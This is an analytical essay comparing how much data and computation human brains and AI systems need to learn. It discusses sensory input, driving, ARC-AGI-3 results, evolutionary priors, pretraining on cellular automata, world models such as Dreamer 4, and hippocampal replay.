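The text used to train language models has grown since LeCun's lecture, to as many as 4 × 10^13 tokens. Each token takes 16 bits to store but carries only about 4 bits of information, because text is fairly predictable. The text therefore contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information. The child's visual input is about 15 times that amount, but only about four times the size of the text as stored.

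The factor of 15 probably overstates how much more data a child receives than a model. The count excludes the predictable part of the text but includes most of the predictable part of vision, and what a child sees usually changes little from one second to the next. If nine-tenths of the visual signal were predictable in this way, excluding it would lower the ratio to 1.5. The count also leaves out the images, audio and video that leading models train on.

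So a person can appear to need 5 OOMs less data than a model, or about 1 OOM more, depending on what counts as data. This choice doesn't affect G, because the brain's lifetime compute already includes the compute used for seeing and hearing.

Steven Byrnes doubts that the volume of sensory data explains much about human learning. He believes that vision supplies more than 99% of that data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he stresses that he hasn't checked these figures and that people disagree about how to calculate them. Yet people who are blind from birth, and people who are deafblind, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, except at things that need the missing sense. If human learning depended on having so much visual data, losing it should do far more damage.

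This is a strong objection to LeCun's comparison. If Byrnes's percentages are right, a blind child gets at most a hundredth of the sensory data a sighted child does, which is less than a large text corpus contains. Blind people still learn to reason, speak and do skilled work, so comparisons of human sensory input with AI training data should include them.

People may still need experience outside language. Blind children touch things, move around, hear what happens when they drop a cup, and can ask about it. A few bits gained by choosing to reach for something may be more useful than millions received passively. Evidence from deafblind people would be the most telling, but there is less of it. People who have never been able to see or hear are rare, many deafblind people have some remaining sight or hearing, and they often need years of intensive teaching by touch to acquire language. These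 cases do show that the number of bits alone is a poor measure of how much a learner has had to learn from.

Pictures haven't helped small language models much so far either. In BabyLM's track for text with images, no team beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and in 2025 the only entry scored well below them. This is a crude comparison, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child experiences, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new challenge aimed at this gap between infants and models that handle more than text.

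### Learning to drive

Driving is a favourite example of human sample efficiency. A teenager can learn in perhaps 30 hours, which is 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla customers' cars have driven 10 billion with a human supervising. Those distances are about 5 and 7 OOMs greater than the teenager's.

But the teenager has already spent about 17 years learning other things. In about 100,000 waking hours, he or she has learned to judge distances, to recognise a cyclist from behind, to guess what a child chasing a ball will do next, and to read road signs. If every one of those hours counted as driving practice, the teenager would have the equivalent of 3 million miles, and the ratios would shrink to about 1.8 and 3.5 OOMs. Counting every hour is too generous, since much of childhood has nothing to do with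 roads, but some of those hours should count.

The network that steers the car also has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has more than 1,000 times as many synapses as that network could have parameters. Smaller networks learn less from each example, so some of the extra miles are due to the small computer rather than a poor learning algorithm.

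Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data is unfair. But he is confident that no general learning algorithm known today would drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

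This version of the argument holds experience fixed, so pointing to the teenager's childhood doesn't answer it. Its weak step is to infer that existing methods can't do this from the fact that nobody has. Carmakers had little reason to try, because they had plenty of cheap driving data and a small onboard computer, and a system raised the way Byrnes describes might need a network far too large for a car. Still, even people who think existing methods could get most of the way mostly concede that some ideas are missing, especially about how a system should keep learning from new experience. Byrnes's argument is good evidence that human learning involves something current methods lack, but it includes no estimate of how much computation the missing part would take.

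### Unfamiliar games

Testing people and AI systems on something new to both is another way to make the comparison fair. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to do this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents ARC-AGI-3's scoring as the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

The test consists of small video games with no instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for each completed level depends on the number of actions the AI takes compared with people playing for the first time:

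score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. *Schema* (2026) reports that later levels carry more weight. There are 25 public games, and the organisers withhold another 110.

The best score the organisers had verified on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize connected it through a "Provider Adapter" (EconoTimes, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

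Much of the improvement came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history, since a player who forgets what earlier moves showed needs many more moves. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude models scored 99% on the public games this way without any change to their parameters, although the team used a stronger model to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better result.

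On these games, AI systems now learn from about as few actions as people do. This matters because a general inability to learn from little experience would have kept their scores low. But the test counts actions, not the computation behind them. GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard setup cost $26,000, or about $470 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set. People also start with assumptions about how games work, and the model starts with training on trillions of tokens.

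### Learning within the context window

GPT-6 Astra works out new games through in-context learning. Its parameters stay the same, and it learns from what is in its context window, the text and other input that a model can use at one time. A large model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the manual once. For tasks like these, a trained model may need no more examples than a person does.

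Like the teenager, a trained model brings a long education to a short lesson. If forecasters counted only the lesson, most of the gap in sample efficiency would disappear for many tasks. The remaining difference is in how much education it takes to become a quick learner. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models were too poorly trained for robust in-context learning. They cite a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that the circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. These circuits find an earlier match to the current text and copy what came next. Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, 19 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. The children Frank describes were already learning at an increasing rate before they were three, on fewer than 40 million words.

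What a model learns in context is also lost when the context ends, unless the system saves notes or the developer trains the model on it. A million-token window holds fewer words than a child in a talkative family hears in a month. Someone who trains for five years to become a surgeon keeps building on what they learned in the first year, and those five years of experience would not fit in the window.

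## Innate knowledge and drives supplied by evolution

A trained model can pick up a new game in a few moves because of what it learned beforehand. People also bring prior knowledge to new tasks, and some of it may come from evolution. The usual estimate of 10^24 FLOP for the brain's computation over a lifetime doesn't count evolution's contribution. If evolution supplied much of what makes people quick learners, part of the gap between brains and AI software comes from their different starting points.

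### What a good prior is worth

A prior is what a learner already assumes before it meets the data in question. Bayes' rule combines it with evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose two people are watching a game and trying to work out its hidden rule, and each move they see is twice as probable under the true rule as under any other. The first person starts with a million rules that all seem equally likely. To become 99% sure of the true one, this person needs its odds to rise from one to a million to 99 to one, a factor of about 10^8, which takes 27 moves. The second person has good reason to consider only ten of the rules and needs 10 moves.

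The prior saves far more computation than data in this example. If checking one rule against one move takes one unit of work, the first observer does 27 million units and the second does 100. Real learners don't check every rule separately, so their savings would differ, but a good prior can still reduce both computation and data.

Innate knowledge saves more data when the learner has to act to get any evidence. In a game that gives no feedback until the player has made ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts (4^10). A player who can rule out two wrong options at each step succeeds about once in 1,000 (2^10), which reduces the attempts needed by 3 orders of magnitude.

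A prior can also do harm. If the true rule is not among the second observer's ten, no number of moves will reveal it.

### Taking away what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such assumptions. They built a game in which the player, given no instructions, climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same structure and shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each.

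| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Game turned on its side, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Textures that hid which surfaces could be used | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 |
| Hidden surfaces, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
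| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All the visual clues about objects masked together | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

For comparison, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures removed the familiar clues. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. In further versions, it did no worse without recognisable objects, visible surfaces or a clear difference between objects and background. It slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, taking nearly twice as long. Its network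 applied the same visual detectors everywhere on the screen, so of these priors, its designers had in effect given it only the assumption that things that look alike work alike.

In the smaller game, the agent used about 1,300 times as many key presses as people, or 3 OOMs. In the larger game, masking the visual clues slowed people by about 1 OOM. We can't subtract the second figure from the first, because the games differed and the agent could not solve the larger one. People playing the masked game also still had a lot of useful knowledge, such as which way things fall.

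The experiment doesn't separate knowledge supplied by evolution from knowledge learned in childhood, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that the most useful assumptions are roughly the ones that babies show earliest. At two months babies expect objects to move as connected wholes, and at three to five months they group things by similarity. They become quick at recognising particular objects only at 18 to 24 months. This suggests an innate contribution to the earliest assumptions, though a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things.

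In another small game, 30 people assumed that the goal was to reach a princess, so they headed straight for her and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Fitting a brain into a genome

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution can pass on. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compares that size with the information needed to wire a brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits. A list of the targets of 10^14 synapses would therefore need

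37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair described the brain. Many of them have other jobs, such as keeping cells alive.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room to list every connection. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to contain rules for growing them instead. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and the cortex may consist largely of one basic circuit repeated many times.

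Short genetic rules can produce quite specific behaviour. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by another species dig the kind their biological parents dig. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that training an artificial network plays the role of both evolution and learning. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning". But he calls humans an outlier, because we spend more of our lives learning than perhaps any other animal. Innate behaviour in other animals is therefore weak evidence about how people learn a subject like chemistry.

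The same arithmetic limits how priors could explain the gap in data between people and language models. At about 4 bits of information per token, DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens contain 1.3 × 10^14 bits, about 20,000 times the capacity of the genome. Evolution can't have given people a stored substitute for all that text, but it could have given them good assumptions, which need little space. Narrowing a million possible rules to ten, as in the example above, takes only about 17 bits.

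In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules can specify a working network. They gave each neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the large network's connections.

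Researchers used a "genome" 322 times smaller than the network it specified to recognise handwritten digits. The network was 94% accurate before any further training, compared with 98% for full training and 10% for guessing. On one video game, performance was still excellent with compression of about 3,500-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. The human brain would need nearly 6 orders of magnitude. The researchers argue that their method should compress larger networks by a larger factor.

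These networks started out more accurate, but they did not learn faster. On a set of colour photographs, a compressed network began at 76% accuracy and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had been trained to 76%. Results on new tasks were mixed. A network learned to read house numbers in fewer passes through the data when it was given a compressed layer from the photograph network than when it was given a direct copy of that layer. But a compressed network for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than an untrained network did. This matters for the brain anchor because human experts mostly learn things that played no part in human evolution, such as tax law, and an innate ability to learn helps them much more with these than an innate skill does.

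### Evolved rewards

Evolution may have encoded knowledge in the brain's learning objectives. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs Convergent Research, makes this case in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers usually train a network to reduce one simple measure of error, such as how badly it predicts the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many such measures for different parts of the brain, and that they switch on at different ages, so that together they would act as a curriculum.

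Asterisk's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The essay compares the learning subsystem to a network that starts with random weights and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies goals and rewards.

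Marblestone uses a spider to illustrate how the two subsystems interact. The steering subsystem has crude vision of its own and makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch. Its inputs include everything the person has learned about the world, so it comes to react to a spider in a book or to the words "there's a spider on your back". Evolution needed to specify only the crude detector and the flinch, and learning extended them to situations that no ancestor met. Similarly, an innate response to friendliness or status could make a child care what a teacher thinks.

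This would explain how such a small genome could help so much. Patel observes that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up little room. Marblestone also cites recent surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found far more varied and specialised cells in the steering regions than in the cortex. Hardwired circuits probably need this variety because neurons that connect without learning have to recognise one another chemically.

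The evidence is indirect, though, and Marblestone calls the idea a "personal hunch". Hardwired regions also control functions such as hunger and body temperature, and would need specialised cells for those even if they did nothing to speed up learning. Nobody knows how most of these cells connect. The brain's efficiency might come mainly from a better learning algorithm, or from the cortex's possible ability to predict any part of its input from any other part, which Marblestone also discusses. He doesn't estimate how much data or computation evolved rewards save. Such rewards explain a child's interest in faces and voices more easily than an adult's progress in algebra, although curiosity may be an evolved reward too.

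If Marblestone is right, the brain's advantage lies in something that developers could add to an AI system at little extra training cost once they knew what it was. Finding it would be the expensive part, and evolution's search was enormous.

### Whether to count evolution's computation

Cotra's report estimated that evolution's search took about 10^41 FLOP, and *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the calculation. Most animals in our evolutionary history were tiny, so Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode worm and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP/s, which implies 10^4 FLOP/s each. Over roughly a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

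The figure is very rough. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects some objections that would raise it and others that would lower it. Rerunning evolution on computers would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which would raise the total. Marius Hobbhahn argues that evolution is an inefficient way to search, so engineers could manage with much less compute.

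Adding evolution's 10^41 FLOP to the lifetime figure would raise B from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. An AI system trained with 10^28 FLOP would then be 13 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, and we could then learn nothing from the brain about the room for improvement.

There is a reasonable case for adding some compute for evolution to an estimate that counts only the brain's learning from birth. A language model starts with random parameters, so its training compute includes the compute needed to learn regularities that a baby's brain may already encode. Counting from birth includes this work for the AI system but omits it for the brain. Cotra gave innate priors, such as those about faces, grammar and simple physics, as one reason to expect AI to need more than 10^24 FLOP. But Cotra's allowance for them was modest, on the grounds that researchers might need some trial and error to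 build the priors in, or a model might need a fixed amount of extra learning to catch up.

The case against adding all of evolution's 10^41 FLOP seems stronger. Most of that computation kept small animals alive, and any resulting information about how to build brains had to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes. Evolution is also slower than learning within a lifetime. Pope calculates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes slightly once.

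Everyone shares the result of evolution's search, but dividing the compute among them isn't enough on its own to make each person's share small. Split among 7 billion people, 10^41 FLOP is still about 10^31 each, or 10 million times the lifetime figure.

The better reason to leave evolution's computation out of B is that the ceiling on software depends on how little computation the best design needs, however long that design takes to find. Evolution's search is the brain's equivalent of the experiments that training figures for AI leave out. That search is still relevant to whether researchers can reach the ceiling. If people learn efficiently because of priors that took a vast search to find, the brain shows that such priors exist, but not that anyone can find them with little computation.

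Cotra also considered a shortcut in which researchers search for something as small as a genome instead of a whole brain. A model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome, would need about 3 × 10^33 FLOP to train, mainly because each training example might last years. Cotra was sceptical because, by the same reasoning, a mouse-sized version that could learn new video games in minutes should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had built one. GPT-6 Astra can now learn unfamiliar games from few actions, but OpenAI used nearly 10^27 FLOP to train it, so little can be inferred about the shortcut from its success.

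### Installing priors in networks

Developers can try to install useful priors by training a network on something simple before it sees any language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used patterns on a 12-by-12 grid of cells. Each cell changes according to its own state and its neighbours' states, under a rule supplied by a small random network. Every sequence has a different rule, so a model can predict what comes next only by working out the rule from what it has already seen. The researchers discarded the most predictable patterns, then trained models on 164 million tokens of the rest before moving on to ordinary text, mathematics or code.

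The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 98 billion tokens of text. When trained on the grid patterns first, it reached the ordinary model's final score with 1.6 times fewer tokens (0.2 OOMs), even counting the grid tokens. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the saving was 1.3-fold (0.1 OOMs). Training compute fell by about the same factors, because the compared models were the same size and used equal computation per token.

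The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. When models had 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the share they solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Programming performance did not improve significantly.

Most of the benefit came through the attention layers. In-context learning depends on match-finding components, and models had 22 times as many of these after the grid training as models with random weights. The grid training looks a little like what evolution may have done for the brain, since the patterns contain no facts about the world but give practice at finding rules.

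Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tried several kinds of structure on a much smaller scale. They first trained GPT-2-style models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text from the BabyLM collection. The best of these models predicted text as well as a model trained without the first stage, using about 60% as many tokens in total. That is again a saving of about 0.2 OOMs in data, and roughly the same in compute.

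But better prediction did not reliably improve scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, where most changes were within about one percentage point. Even random numbers improved prediction slightly, so some of the gain may come from better-scaled starting weights. Lee and colleagues checked for this with a model whose starting weights imitated the simple statistics of trained weights, and the grid patterns still did better.

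The two studies disagree about whether ordinary text would have worked as well. Lee and colleagues found that training on 164 million grid tokens helped more than training on 1.6 billion tokens of extra text. Veitsman and colleagues found that English Wikipedia beat every artificial source by a wide margin. The amount of text in the main training stage may explain the difference. Extra text adds little when that stage contains billions of tokens, but it helps more when the stage is limited to about as much text as a child encounters.

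McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, drew thousands of artificial languages from an explicit prior, a Bayesian model that favours simple rules. One such language is any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of a network learned one language, and the researchers adjusted the original so that later copies would learn better. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples. After training on English, it also handled recursion, in which one phrase sits inside another of the same kind, better than a standard network.

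*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this method gives the network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout learning. The network only gets favourable starting weights, which further training can undo. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55, the network increasingly memorised its examples and did worse on new strings. The network also failed to learn the a's and b's rule in full. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, it could tell where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 of each, whereas the Bayesian model had learned the rule for any length.

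The starting weights still helped. After only ten examples, none with more than four of each letter, the network was correct on examples with up to 51 of each. Few learners without a helpful starting point would generalize that far from so little data.

That is a large saving in data, but the saving in computation depends on how often the trained network is reused. The network trained on 25,000 practice languages before the one it was supposed to learn. For a single new language, this would almost certainly take more computation than ordinary training on a larger set of examples, but the computation used for practice would hardly matter if it were spread over millions of new languages.

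## Learning from imagined, replayed and chosen experience

McCoy and Griffiths's network practised on 25,000 artificial languages that the researchers generated. A learner can also generate its own practice. If it can predict how its surroundings will respond, it can use those predictions to test many actions and carry out only the promising ones.

### How an agent practises in a learned model

"Model-free" reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour using only its real attempts. "Model-based" methods also train a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. A typical method works like this:

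1. The agent acts for a while and records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed.
2. The world model trains on these records until it predicts the next observation and reward well.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent picks again from there. Researchers call this chain of predictions an imagined rollout.
4. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come when the rollout stops. The estimated value of a rollout with H steps is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H V, where each r is a predicted reward, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
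5. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher value than the critic expected, and less likely if it led to a lower one.
6. The agent returns to the real environment, and the new records correct the world model's mistakes.

Steps 3 to 5 can run many times for each real attempt, so the agent needs less real experience but more computation. The agent can also use the world model when deciding what to do, as a chess player thinks a few moves ahead.

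Prediction errors limit how far ahead an agent can usefully look. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a 15-step prediction is entirely right 86% of the time and a 100-step prediction only 37%. People avoid some of this error by planning in larger steps. For example, someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport, not about each footstep. Most world models predict one small step at a time.

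### Minecraft and Atari

Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find one without recordings of human play or a curriculum. All its trained agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps per second, that is almost 1,400 hours of play.

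*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned without any live practice. Its training data was 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid contractors. A network with 1.6 billion parameters first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, then to copy those actions and predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practised those tasks in imagined rollouts that started from recorded moments.

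In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games. That is far below human performance, but OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, which trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got past making sticks. An agent that started from Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model and learned only by copying players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

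The researchers also helped Dreamer 4 by giving it the order of the tasks that lead to a diamond. It needed nearer goals of some kind because, with its discount factor γ of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of an immediate one, and one 24,000 steps away counts for practically nothing.

The world model learned mostly from video alone. When the researchers gave it all the video but the players' actions for only 100 hours, it predicted the effects of actions 85% as well as a model given all the actions by one measure, and equally well by another. This is a little like a child who, after years of watching other people, needs much less practice to connect their movements with his or her own.

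Imagined play takes a lot of computation. Dreamer 4 represents each frame with 256 tokens and runs its network four times to generate each frame. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a second of imagined Minecraft takes about 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP, not counting attention or the network that draws the images. An ordinary computer can run the real game, so imagined play makes sense only when real play is slow, dangerous or unavailable.

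Atari games allow a more direct comparison with people. The Atari 100K test gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human performance is 1. The agent in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model to search through possible actions before it moves. It also re-evaluates old experience with its current model, which gives better estimates of how good those situations were. Its mean score across the games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

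But the agent beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix contribute more than half of the total, and without them the mean falls to about 1.3. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the agent scored 100 points and people scored almost 70,000. The agent scored zero in Freeway. A world model can't help much with rewards the agent has never found, and people start with ideas about where to look.

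Agents can also get good results from two hours of play without a world model. BBF, a model-free agent, had a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92 in the same comparison. It relies on a large network and heavy reuse of recorded experience. The original deep-learning agent for Atari updated its network once every four steps, whereas BBF works best with eight updates per step, 32 times as many. BBF learns to predict its own future internal states, but it doesn't use those predictions to practise or plan.

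Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. This raised the mean of the middle half of scores from 0.84 to 0.96, but took about eight times as much computation. Enlarging a single network to the same size took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72. World models have also improved. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new record on the same measure.

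More efficient planning can reduce the computation needed. On a set of simulated movement tasks, Wang and colleagues' agent did about as well as TD-MPC2 while predicting 32 imagined states per decision, compared with TD-MPC2's 9,216.

### World models in language models

Developers don't generally train language models in a learned simulator. They mostly use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the real answer. There are narrower exceptions, such as using one model to play a customer while training another in customer service. Outside language, Waymo and Tesla train their driving systems in learned simulations of traffic.

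Language models learn a good deal about how the world works from text, and they can use this knowledge by reasoning in words before they act. GPT-6 Astra did this in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level in a run with OpenAI's adapter. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

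More thinking per move also made the test cheaper. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Each move required another call to the model, so avoiding bad moves saved more money than the extra reasoning cost. Planning seems to have reduced both the experience and the computation needed here.

It is less clear that a model needs to build an explicit simulator. *Tycho* (2026) compares agents on the 25 public games. The best of its three methods for maintaining a world model as a program scored 9.42 points more than having none, and the gains from the other two were small enough to be chance. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested four agents with access to code. The one that checked its simulator against everything it had seen always came first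 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With GPT-5.6 at maximum effort, an agent that only had to describe the game in words finished every level in 41% fewer actions than people. These games were public before GPT-5.6 came out, so that result may not carry over to new games.

### Replay in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories, contains cells that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat rests or pauses, these cells often fire in quick sequences that trace a path through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this replay.

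Replay can go beyond what the animal has done. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes sequences that predict where a rat is about to run, and others that trace an unpleasant path just before the rat avoids it. These sequences could reflect planning, but in an experiment that could separate past from future behaviour, replay didn't match the rat's next choice. It favoured places where the rat had found rewards before and places it hadn't visited recently. The review suggests that such replay may prepare an animal for later behaviour and protect old memories from being overwritten.

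*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* supports the view that replay is used for planning. Its network could either move through a maze or pause to imagine a route. The network reproduced patterns in how people behaved in the same kind of task, and its imagined routes resembled replay recorded in rats. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents an opposing model, which reproduces many of the known findings without assuming that replay is meant to improve decisions. In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan (2025) propose another use for replay, which is to work out in advance what would be worth exploring.

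Brains and machines also resemble each other in which experiences they replay. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* links replay to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Feigenbaum and colleagues' agent similarly replays experiences for which its predictions were most wrong. But none of this work measures how much less experience a person needs because of replay, and most of the direct recordings come from rats.

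Training a language model on the same text more than once is a simple form of replay. Up to about four passes can help almost as much as training on the same amount of new text. This reduces the amount of new text needed, but not the computation.

### Whether imagined games count as experience

Byrnes thinks comparisons between AI and human learning should count imagined experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played about 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games with a real board to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still count all 40 million. His reason is that people mostly stop attending to their senses when they replay a memory or play chess in their heads, so imagined experience replaces real experience rather than adding to it.

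The objection seems right for any comparison of how much people and machines practise. Someone who imagined a whole game every minute for 16 hours a day would need 114 years to get through 40 million games. AlphaZero was stronger than any person by the end of its training, so matching a good player would have taken fewer games. Still, conscious imagination alone can't make up the difference. Unconscious simulation might, if it ran thousands of times faster than real life, but Byrnes doesn't find that plausible.

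The distinction between real and imagined experience is useful when training a robot that breaks when it falls, because only the real attempts can damage it. The distinction doesn't affect G, because an AI system's training compute includes its imagined games, and the brain's 10^24 FLOP includes whatever compute the brain uses for replay and imagination.

### Choosing what to learn

Choosing one's own evidence can save both data and computation. Suppose someone wants to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. With records of tests at random temperatures, they would probably need a thousand or more. If they choose each temperature to halve the remaining range, ten tests are enough.

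Language models don't choose their pretraining text, though developers filter it. A trained model can choose what to look up or which experiment to run, and ARC-AGI-3 rewards choosing well. But what the model finds out usually stays in its context.

People also get corrected on their own mistakes. A learner that only copies experts rarely sees how to recover from an error, yet if it goes wrong on 1% of steps, it will make at least one mistake in 63% of its 100-step attempts. Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that practice helps with this. Its imagined practice improved on copying alone at every stage, and by more for the harder items.

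Language models already learn from their own attempts when developers train them on problems with checkable answers. This reduces the need for human demonstrations but can take a lot of computation, because a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, even after an attempt of 10,000 tokens. A teacher who points to the faulty step conveys much more. Some developers now provide more detailed feedback through on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades each token that a weaker one writes. This can save both data and computation, not counting the data and computation used to train the stronger model.

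Language models train mostly on human writing, so they have learned from more people than any person has, but they need a lot of teaching. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that today's models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it, and that the original paper wouldn't have been enough. A new technique invented by AI would have no such literature. AI could write one, but models often learn less from purely synthetic text than from a mixture that includes human writing.

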